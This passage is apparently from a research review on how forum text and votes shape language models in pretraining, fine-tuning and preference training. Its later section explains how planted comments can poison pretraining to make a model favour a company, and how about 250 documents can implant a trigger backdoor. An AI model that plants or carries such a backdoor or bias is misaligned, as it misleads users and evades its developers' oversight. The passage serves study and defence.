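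One could test this by training matched models on high-voted and low-voted ELI5 answers of the same length. The result would also matter for post-training, where some developers use votes as preference data.

### How far the result applies

Ordinary pretraining corpora contain far less of this text than the experiment used. In the researchers' collection, 2.8% of posts had more than 500 reactions and about half had 30 tokens or fewer. Since popularity and length are nearly unrelated, only about 1.4% of posts would be both popular and short enough to count as junk by the engagement measure. Training on random posts also did harm, so leaving out the viral ones wouldn't make X a safe source.

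A bigger difference is that the assistants were trained on the posts after everything else, and text used late in training can have an outsized effect, as stories about badly behaved AI did. Xing and colleagues argue that developers who update a finished model may well use a narrow set of recent text, and the experiment is a reasonable warning for them. They don't claim to imitate pretraining from scratch, and they caution against applying the results to Reddit, where threads are longer and organised by subject. Dolma's rule that Reddit comments must have at least 500 characters would have excluded all the short posts in this study.

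The comparison with people adds little. According to Science News Explores' *Got brain rot?*, some experts warn that such content harms young people's memory and attention, while others say the measured effects are not that strong. People who scroll through posts also aren't trained to predict every word, as language models are. Much of the result can be described as the model learning to answer like a short post, without any reference to cognitive decline.

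As of late 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication or a detailed rebuttal. The comparisons with web pages, random posts and popularity alone most need repeating, with several runs each, because they all used Llama 3 8B, the most sensitive model.

The study also doesn't show whether the models came to believe anything false. The style definition of junk includes conspiracy theories and misinformation, but also adverts and boasts about holidays, and none of the tests covers the claims in the posts. A model could score worse on science questions because it stopped reasoning, even if it learned no new false claims.

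## Fine-tuning on forum questions, answers and votes

Developers also use forum text in post-training, where a few hundred examples can noticeably change how a model answers. A forum question and its best answer resemble an exchange with an assistant, so a model can learn by imitating them. Developers can also use forum votes as a substitute for human judgements about which of two answers is better.

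### Eighteen Chinese sources

Liang, Bai and colleagues (2024) collected 45,173 instructions and answers from 18 sources for *COIG-CQIA* to find out which Chinese websites make good fine-tuning data. The sources included Zhihu, the question-and-answer site that also supplied examples of good text for a pretraining corpus, and Ruozhiba, a board on Baidu's Tieba forum where people post absurd questions and wordplay. In a typical Ruozhiba post, someone asks why the police don't make arrests in prisons, since prisons are full of criminals.

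They fine-tuned two base models, Qwen2 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 2 with 13 billion, on one source at a time. The models then attempted tasks from Belle-Eval, a Chinese test that includes brainstorming, summarising, maths and coding. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the results, and the table shows the average scores.

| Fine-tuning set | Who wrote the answers | Qwen2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
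| None | – | 53.7 | 6.9 |
| Ruozhiba | GPT-4, with human checks | 83.5 | 42.7 |
| Human values | Mostly human annotators | 72.8 | 39.9 |
| Zhihu | Users | 63.7 | 26.5 |
| SegmentFault, a programmers' forum | Users | 58.6 | 24.3 |
| Douban, a review site for books and films | Users | 47.0 | 22.2 |
| WikiHow | Contributors | 30.2 | 18.6 |
| All 18 sources | Mixed | 68.7 | 41.9 |

Qwen2 scored 20 points higher when fine-tuned on Ruozhiba than on Zhihu, even though Liang and colleagues had chosen the Zhihu answers carefully. They started with 10 million answers, kept those with more than 50 upvotes, removed any with sensitive keywords, had GPT-4 score the rest, and then had people review them, which left fewer than one in a thousand.

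Ruozhiba also produced the best Qwen2 model in all ten categories, including coding, although its jokes are unlikely to have taught the model to code. Douban's reviews and synopses contain no maths lessons, yet they raised the maths score from 46.2 to 81.0. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from changing how the model presented answers it could already produce.

A better grade from GPT-4o didn't mean that a model knew more. After Qwen2 was fine-tuned on all 18 sources, its Belle-Eval average rose by 15 points, but its scores on two Chinese multiple-choice exams fell, from 83.2 to 76.9 on C-Eval and from 83.9 to 77.5 on CMMLU. Most of the training text came from encyclopedias, exams and other sources outside forums, so the fall isn't evidence against forum text in particular.

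### Who wrote the Ruozhiba answers

Forum users wrote the Ruozhiba questions but not the answers. Liang and colleagues took the 500 most upvoted threads and used their titles as questions. They discarded toxic titles and those that weren't answerable questions, which left 240. People then identified the trap in each question and prompted GPT-4 until it answered correctly. (The paper nevertheless lists the whole dataset as human-generated.)

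Liang and colleagues credit the questions, arguing that riddles and linguistic traps exercise a model's reasoning. But the answers could explain the result just as well. Unlike the Zhihu answers, they were written by GPT-4, which gave Qwen2 a much stronger assistant to imitate. The grader, GPT-4o, is from the same family and may have overrated replies that sounded like GPT-4, since language models can favour their own writing.

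The amount of training differed too. Liang and colleagues report five passes through the data in batches of 128 examples, which gives about 10 parameter updates for the 240 Ruozhiba examples and about 350 for the 8,837 listed for Zhihu. The Ruozhiba model therefore had less opportunity to acquire faults from the data or lose abilities it already had. That matters because some of the larger sets, such as WikiHow and Douban, left Qwen2 with a lower average score than no fine-tuning at all.

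The grader's preferences can't be the whole explanation, because another model scored 81.3 on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, after training on Ruozhiba and 75.8 after training on Zhihu. GPT-4's answers or the small number of training updates could also explain the gap.

A fairer experiment would have GPT-4 answer 240 ordinary Zhihu questions and have forum users answer the Ruozhiba questions. Researchers could train a model on each set for the same number of updates and ask people to grade the replies. Without such a comparison, the 83.5 is weak evidence for the value of Ruozhiba's questions and no evidence for the quality of forum answers.

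### Rewriting exam questions as riddles

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from "Silly" Questions Improves Large Language Models, But Only Slightly*, tested the style of the questions separately. They had GPT-4 describe what made the Ruozhiba set distinctive, which produced eight rules, such as "counterintuitive thinking" and "blurring the conceptual boundaries". GPT-4 then rewrote about 13,000 exam questions from MMLU's training set, once for each rule. The answers stayed the same and the test was multiple choice, so neither answers written by GPT-4 nor its preferences as a grader could affect the result.

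Researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant on each version of the questions. Training raised its MMLU score by about 0.54% at best, and the silly style contributed almost none of that. The model scored 66.28 after training on the best rewritten set, compared with 66.27 after training on the original questions. The other seven rewritten sets did no better than the originals.

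Scores in some subjects rose or fell by more than the average change. They tended to fall in science and maths, while some rules helped slightly in the humanities. The table shows the change from the model trained on the original questions, in percentage points. The last column comes from a second experiment with about 4,000 questions.

| Subject and rule | 13,000 questions | 4,000 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
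| Global facts, counterintuitive thinking | +5.0 | +1.0 |
| Econometrics, blurred concepts | −6.1 | 0.0 |
| Sociology, all eight rules | −2.5 to −5.0 | 0.0 to −1.5 |
| Nutrition, all eight rules | −2.0 to −3.9 | −1.0 to −3.3 |

Most of the striking changes shrank or vanished in the smaller experiment. The global facts test has only 100 questions, so a gain of 5 points means five more correct answers. In sociology, all eight models were compared with the same baseline, which may have scored high by chance. The fall in nutrition scores is the most convincing of these changes because it appeared for every rule in both experiments, but the largest drop was only 12 questions out of about 300.

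The study doesn't show that the original Ruozhiba questions are useless. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 mostly made the exam questions flowery instead of clever. For example, it turned a plain question about how fish get oxygen into one about where they "draw their breath from, to continue their aquatic dance". Llama 3 had also been through post-training already, so it had less to learn about answering questions than the base version of Qwen2.

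### LIMA and the choice of forum answers

An older experiment suggests why a tiny dataset can have such a large effect. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 examples. People judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. In the source-mixture equation, fine-tuning would make the model continue a question as a helpful answerer would, without changing much of what it has learned about what such people write.

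Of the 1,000 examples, 400 came from Stack Exchange, 200 from WikiHow, and 150 from r/WritingPrompts, a subreddit where people write stories from a given premise. The team wrote 200 more and took the remaining 50 from an existing dataset.

Zhou and colleagues trusted votes on Stack Exchange much more than votes on Reddit. They used a program to select Stack Exchange answers with a score of at least 10. They picked stories from Reddit by hand, because witty or sarcastic comments there often got more votes than informative ones. They used 70 questions from r/AskReddit only to test the model, because the top answers were "not necessarily reliable".

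"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" compared 7-billion-parameter models trained on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples, either filtered or unfiltered. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the models' answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6, and the model trained on filtered data scored 0.5 points higher. Besides checking votes, the filter removed answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers. The comparison therefore can't show how much the votes contributed. The grades also measured helpfulness, which isn't the same as accuracy.

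Length alone might explain much of the benefit. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained models on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from standard datasets. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 rated these models higher than ones trained on LIMA's hand-picked set. But language models used as graders may score long answers higher, which could explain part of the result.

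Variety seems to matter as well. Filtered Stack Exchange data produced better models than WikiHow, even though WikiHow's articles are carefully edited. WikiHow was also the worst source for Qwen2 in the Chinese experiment. Both teams point to WikiHow's prompts as a reason, since nearly all of them ask how to do something.

One of LIMA's replies shows how a model can assert something false about itself by writing like a forum user. Someone wanted to drug a neighbour's barking dog, and the model replied, "I have used Benadryl (diphenhydramine) to quiet dogs before." It should have objected to the plan. The filter for LIMA's Stack Exchange examples had removed first-person answers, so this habit may have come from posts in the pretraining corpus.

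### How votes become training signals

Fine-tuning on chosen answers uses votes only to select what the model imitates, while preference training uses them to compare answers. Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of Reddit comments, contains 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits. Each pair has two direct replies to the same post and a label for the one users preferred.

Early comments are visible for longer and so collect more votes, which makes it unfair to compare scores alone. The dataset therefore includes a pair of comments only if the higher-scoring one came later. Suppose someone asks whether goldfish forget everything within seconds. At noon, a user explains that people have trained goldfish to press levers, and the comment gets 40 points. An hour later, another user replies with a joke and gets 300. The pair goes into the dataset with the joke as the preferred answer. If the joke had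 come first, the researchers would have left the pair out.

A developer can use such pairs to train a reward model. The usual loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other))

where r is the reward model's score for an answer and σ again turns a number into a probability. If both comments get the same score, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred one scores 2 points higher, the loss falls to 0.13. Training on the goldfish pair would therefore raise the joke's score relative to the explanation's. The formula ignores the size of the victory, so 300 votes against 40 has the same effect as 41 against 40. The Stanford researchers suggest training only on clear wins, such as pairs where one comment has at least twice the other's score.

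The researchers chose well-moderated subreddits where people value helpful answers with some objective basis, but they warn that the preferred comment isn't necessarily more factual, since most comments include no citations. They name r/AskHistorians as an exception because its moderators expect citations, but it supplies only 0.9% of the pairs, compared with 8.5% from r/AskScienceFiction, a subreddit for questions about fictional worlds.

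The timing rule also doesn't remove the bias caused by Reddit's public display of scores. People are more likely to upvote a comment that already has a high score, so a few lucky early votes can put one comment ahead of an equally good one.

What earns votes also varies from one subreddit to another. A model trained on all 18 picked the preferred comment 72% to 73% of the time, but the researchers warn that a model trained on cooking questions will do badly on questions about cars. If votes mainly measured correctness or clarity, a model trained on one subreddit would probably do better on others.

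### What Reddit users reward

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for the traits that distinguish preferred answers in seven datasets, including an updated version of the Stanford one. They trained a small network to find recurring differences between paired answers and had a language model describe each difference. They then estimated how much each trait changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. These are some of their results for Reddit.

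| Trait of the comment | Change in chance of winning, percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Concise, direct advice | +31 |
| Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |
| A definitive answer | +8 |
| Informal language or slang | +7 |
| No measurements, exact data or links | +7 |
| A joke or one-liner instead of detailed guidance | +3 |
| A brief reply without substance | −12 |

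Reddit users reward useful answers, but they also reward confidence, and they seem to prefer comments without the figures and links that would let a reader check them. This fits the earlier finding that higher-voted answers tend to contain slightly less explicit reasoning.

The estimates are rough. Only 12 of the 25 Reddit traits had a statistically significant link to votes, and the 3-point effect for jokes is small, though a separate comparison of datasets found that flippant jokes helped on Reddit but hurt in two datasets where people rated chatbot replies. The trait descriptions are also imprecise, since one trait involving detailed explanations raised the chance of winning by 29 points and another lowered it by 10.

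Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about maths and code, so their results can't show how often Reddit users vote for a false answer over a true one.

Reddit votes may be better than ratings from a chatbot's own users for training a model not to flatter. Reddit users favoured comments that were critical and emphasised negative consequences, whereas raters in another dataset, Community Alignment, marked such answers down. One likely reason is that most people voting on a Reddit comment didn't ask the question, so praise for a bad plan may please the poster but offers the other voters little.

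A model trained on these votes might therefore flatter less but sound more certain and casual. Movva and colleagues didn't train an assistant on Reddit votes to test this. They warn that developers often combine several preference datasets, and that conflicting preferences may cancel out or change a model in unexpected ways. If one dataset rewards jokes and another penalises them, how often the assistant jokes could depend on how many pairs come from each.

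Some researchers want a model to learn these social qualities. *KARMA* (2026) describes a reward model meant to make conversation more effective, trained on about 80,000 Reddit posts and 400,000 comments. The researchers argue that karma, the points Reddit users earn from votes, reflects humour, relevance, tone and a sense of what suits the situation. They count a comment as rewarding if its score is at least 40% of the score of the comment above it. A 4-point reply to a 10-point comment therefore counts as rewarding, but a 300-point reply to a 1,000-point comment does not.

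This rule adjusts for audience size but does not measure accuracy. To find out whether assistants also learn falsehoods from the votes, researchers could collect pairs in which a popular comment is wrong and a less popular one is right. They could train one assistant to prefer the popular comment in each pair and another to prefer the correct one, then test both on misconceptions that the pairs don't cover.

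## Planted comments and machine-written answers

Companies already promote their products on Reddit to influence AI search tools, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, and some users post answers that a chatbot wrote for them. Most experiments on forum text still assume that ordinary users wrote it and meant what they wrote. Researchers have studied planted text mainly in simulations, and they measure chatbot text with detectors that make mistakes.

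### From a comment section to a corpus

Most planted comments would never reach a model, because developers discard most of what they crawl. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many would get through by multiplying three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

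Researchers searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced the comments with invented ones in saved copies of pages, and processed those copies with the software used to build Dolma 3, the training corpus for Olmo 3. The program that strips out menus and layout kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

Only 5.5% of the pages then passed the filters. Rules about things like length and repetition kept 28.8%, the language filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. Multiplying 0.034 by 0.719 and 0.055 gives about 0.13%.

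The planted text caused few of the rejections, since only 7.2% of pages passed even with their original comments. The filters score whole pages, so a two-sentence comment is more likely to pass if it appears under a well-written article.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. However, the 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages, most of which never reach the corpus, while Wikipedia's is a share of the documents in the final corpus. If pages with comments passed the filters as often as other pages, about 2.4% of the final documents (3.4% × 71.9%) would contain text from a comment section. Comments would therefore probably look even more important if both shares were measured on the same basis.

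But the estimate also assumes that every page with comments would accept a planted one. In a separate count, only about 23% of the pages with a comment system took comments from people without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the 0.13% to about 0.03%. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, so their figures don't account for spam filters or moderators that might delete a comment before a crawler arrives. They tested one developer's filters, and other companies' filters may be stricter or looser.

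Graf and colleagues used the same method to rule out adverts as a way to get text into a corpus. They found no text adverts in more than a million advertising slots in the archive, because the crawler saves a page before its adverts load.

They also tested whether planted text survives when a developer has a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, compared with 1.2% for strings of random characters. Rewriting therefore filters out obvious junk but keeps most fluent opinions, while removing the style that might have helped a model discount them.

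### Training models to favour a company

Graf and colleagues adapted a test from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) to see how such text affects a model. They pretrained models of five sizes on web text from Dolma 3, mixing in many copies of 40 short questions and answers about one pair of companies. The planted text favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna.

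They then tested each model on 20 new questions about the same two companies. Each question had two possible answers, identical except that the company names were swapped. The score was how often the model assigned a higher probability to the answer praising the favoured company. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary conversations without planted text and tested them again.

Models trained without planted text scored between 51% and 57%, close to no preference. The table shows how many percentage points higher models scored when planted text made up 0.001% or 0.1% of their pretraining tokens.

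| Parameters | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.1% | Fine-tuned, 0.001% | Fine-tuned, 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

At the higher share, the base models shifted by about 20 points regardless of size. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept 40% of its shift, the 709-million-parameter model kept 4%, and the largest kept 14%.

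When planted text made up 0.001% of the training data, its effect on base models grew with model size, but larger models also trained on more planted text. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens and the smallest on 2.6 billion, so the same share gave the largest model 20 times as many copies as the smallest. Each planted example was about 50 tokens long. The largest model would have trained on each one roughly 260 times at a share of 0.001%, and roughly 26,000 times at 0.1%. The lower share is more realistic. If one such comment appeared in 0.13% of a corpus's documents, and the documents averaged 1,000 tokens, planted text would make up about 0.0065% of the corpus.

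These results suggest that a larger base model is no harder to influence, but that fine-tuning removes most of the influence. They don't show that the remaining influence disappears in models hundreds of times larger. That influence was slightly greater at 1.3 billion parameters than at 709 million, but each score comes from only 60 questions across the three pairs, so a change of one or two points could be noise. Planted text without question-and-answer labels, which looks most like a real comment, shifted the largest base model by 18.2 points and left no measurable preference after fine-tuning.

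Fine-tuning may also have hidden some of the preference rather than removing it. The researchers tested the base models with questions in the same format as the planted text, but tested the fine-tuned models with questions in a chat format. According to the source-mixture equation, the planted text should influence an answer less when the question looks less like that text. Asking the fine-tuned models the same questions in several formats would help separate the two explanations.

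Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the rest of the page and comparing successive crawls to find comments added in between. A developer could also remove every comment, but would lose the genuine ones.

### Backdoors and beliefs

A different kind of attack, planting a backdoor, can take much less text. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included a few documents linking a trigger to gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but 100 documents were not enough for the attack to work.

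The number of documents needed stayed about the same even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

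When 250 planted documents teach a model to respond to a trigger, they are its only evidence about what follows the trigger, because the trigger appears nowhere else in the corpus. Many other documents already make claims about goldfish, so success with a trigger doesn't show that 250 forum posts can change what a model believes about them. Suppose 100,000 documents say how long goldfish remember things, and 49% of them repeat the three-second myth. Adding 250 more that repeat it raises the share to 49.1%.

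A backdoor also leaves the model's other answers unchanged. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), backdoored models showed the planted behaviour on 0.0% of ordinary prompts after post-training. Under the definition used for the goldfish myth, a belief has to appear across many wordings, including ones nobody planned for, so this behaviour would not count as a belief.

For beliefs, the balance of true and false text matters more. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued pretraining existing models on mixtures of true and false statements. The higher the proportion of false statements, the more often the models gave the false answer. Individual beliefs tended to flip suddenly, and the models adopted some claims more easily than others after the same exposure. When all the added statements on a subject were false, a shift appeared after about 100,000 tokens. A rare subject is therefore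 probably easier to influence than a common one, because there is less true text to counter the false text. Graf and colleagues' company comparisons may have been easy to influence for this reason.

### Counting machine-written posts

Forum text can be machine-written even when nobody is planning an attack. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, trained a detector on text from people and from 12 language models. They used it to check about 1.2 million articles on the blogging site Medium, 245,000 answers on Quora and 982,000 comments on Reddit. The last column shows how often the detector wrongly flagged human-written text.

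| Site | Flagged in early 2022 | Highest month | Last month measured | False positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 1.8% | 37.0% | 37.0% (October 2024) | 1.8% |
| Quora | 2.1% | 39.0% | about 20% (October 2024) | 1.4% |
| Reddit | 1.3% | 3.0% | 2.5% (July 2024) | 1.7% |

Quora's figure peaked in August 2023 and then fell by almost half. Sun and colleagues link the rise to Poe, the chatbot service that Quora launched that year, and suggest that users later lost interest in it.

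A detector's raw figure needs correcting for two kinds of error:

flagged share = m × d + (1 − m) × f

Here m is the true share of machine-written text, d is the proportion of it that the detector catches, and f is the false-positive rate. If the detector catches 98% of machine-written text, about 19% of Quora's new text in autumn 2024 was machine-written. If it catches only 70%, the share was about 27%.

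The correction changes the estimate more for Reddit. With the table's false-positive rate of 1.7%, the true share of machine-written comments in July 2024 comes to 0.8%. But the detector flagged only 1.3% of comments before ChatGPT existed, so its error rate on these comments must have been lower than 1.7%. Using 1.3% instead gives a share of about 1.2%. Both estimates are small enough that a slight change in the detector's behaviour could account for much of them.

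The share of machine-written comments on Reddit also varies widely between communities. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, ran a detector on 9 million long comments posted in 51 subreddits between 2022 and 2024. They counted a comment as machine-written only if the detector was at least 99% sure. The share reached 6.3% on r/askscience in July 2023 but never rose above 1.3% on r/politics. Lowering the threshold to 95% doubled the overall estimate, so the overall level is much less certain than the differences between subreddits.

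The highest share, 8.5%, came from r/teenagers, where the detector had also flagged comments before ChatGPT's release. La Cava and colleagues attribute these earlier comments to older text-generating programs. But they describe the comments as repetitive and unpunctuated, and teenagers can write that way too, so the detector may have flagged human writing.

Detectors can also be less accurate for some groups of people than for others. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), an old detector built for GPT-2 flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts by users who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by other users. A developer who deleted everything this detector flagged would lose a slightly larger share of the first group's writing.

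### Newer figures for Reddit

The most recent data come from Pangram, which sells an AI detector. Its browser extension checked about a million posts that consenting users saw on five sites between April and June 2026. PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows* reports that 4.4% of the Reddit content was flagged as AI-written, the lowest share of the five sites. Pangram classified 98.1% of Reddit replies as human-written, but 11.6% of the posts that start threads as AI-written.

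Pangram puts its false-positive rate at 1 in 10,000. Its chief executive told 404 Media that the true shares of AI text are probably higher, because people who install an AI detector are likely to avoid or block accounts that post it. The data also exclude posts under 50 words.

According to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*, Pangram classified 3% of Reddit posts with 50 to 250 words as fully AI-generated, and 13% of longer ones. Developers often prefer longer posts for training data. Dolma's filters, for instance, removed Reddit comments under 500 characters. Applying such a rule to new Reddit text would probably leave a higher share of machine-written text. Quality classifiers may have the same effect, especially those trained partly on text written by language models.

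Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, tested whether machine-written text had spread faster in some Reddit communities than in others. They compared the change in machine-written text from 2021–22 to 2024–25 in advice communities, such as r/legaladvice, with the change in hobby communities, such as r/knitting. This method cancels any error that stays constant over time, but it can't measure the total amount of machine-written text. The share of machine-written posts rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities. They found no such difference in comments.

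The result for comments is weak evidence that people still write them. Ibrahim and Zaki tested their main detector on pairs of comments, one written by a person and one by a language model. For three of the four language models, it gave the machine-written comment the higher score only 55% to 66% of the time (guessing would achieve 50%). A second detector did so 70% to 94% of the time, depending on the model. Comments written by the models that are hardest to detect could have become more common without either detector showing the increase.

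### Forums as a record of human experience

Reddit's users kept asking each other for help after ChatGPT's release. In the first six months, posting in advice communities rose 5.1% relative to hobby communities, and Ibrahim and Zaki could rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. An earlier study they cite found that activity on Stack Overflow fell 25%.

Reddit may even have become a better source of human writing relative to the rest of the web. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), used an open version of Pangram's detector on English pages from Common Crawl. The detector found signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of the pages crawled in July 2026, and on about 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a machine-readable date, so the 35% may not hold for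 all new pages. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, most of them presumably by mistake, but that error rate is far too low to explain the rise.

Machine-written answers matter most on questions about people's experiences. If thirty owners of a car report that its gearbox failed, their posts are evidence about the gearbox, but thirty chatbot answers making the same claim may all be based on one article. La Cava and colleagues found that, in every kind of community they studied, human comments more often drew parallels with personal experience, while machine-written ones expressed more admiration and appreciation. But detectors may also flag a genuine account that its author asked a chatbot to polish. Sun and colleagues trained their detector on chatbot-polished posts, which they labelled as machine-written.

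Machine-written answers could make forum text more or less accurate. Suppose 40 of 100 forum answers about goldfish repeat the three-second myth, and a chatbot then writes 20 of the 100 in place of people. The number repeating the myth falls to 32 if the chatbot answers correctly, and rises to 52 if it repeats the myth. The chatbot also tends to make the same mistake each time, while people's mistakes vary, and models learn consistent errors most readily.

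Voting may not filter out these answers. La Cava and colleagues compared the scores of human and machine-written comments in 102 combinations of subreddit and month. They found a consistent difference in 26, and in 25 of those the machine-written comments scored higher. Sun and colleagues found the reverse on Medium, where human articles averaged 128 likes and machine-written ones averaged 69. Neither comparison fully accounts for a post's subject or its author's popularity.

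A developer who wants accounts written by people can use forum archives from before November 2022, which contain very little chatbot text. Those archives can't include anyone's experience with a medicine or car that came out later. For those experiences, the developer needs new posts and a way to tell who wrote them.
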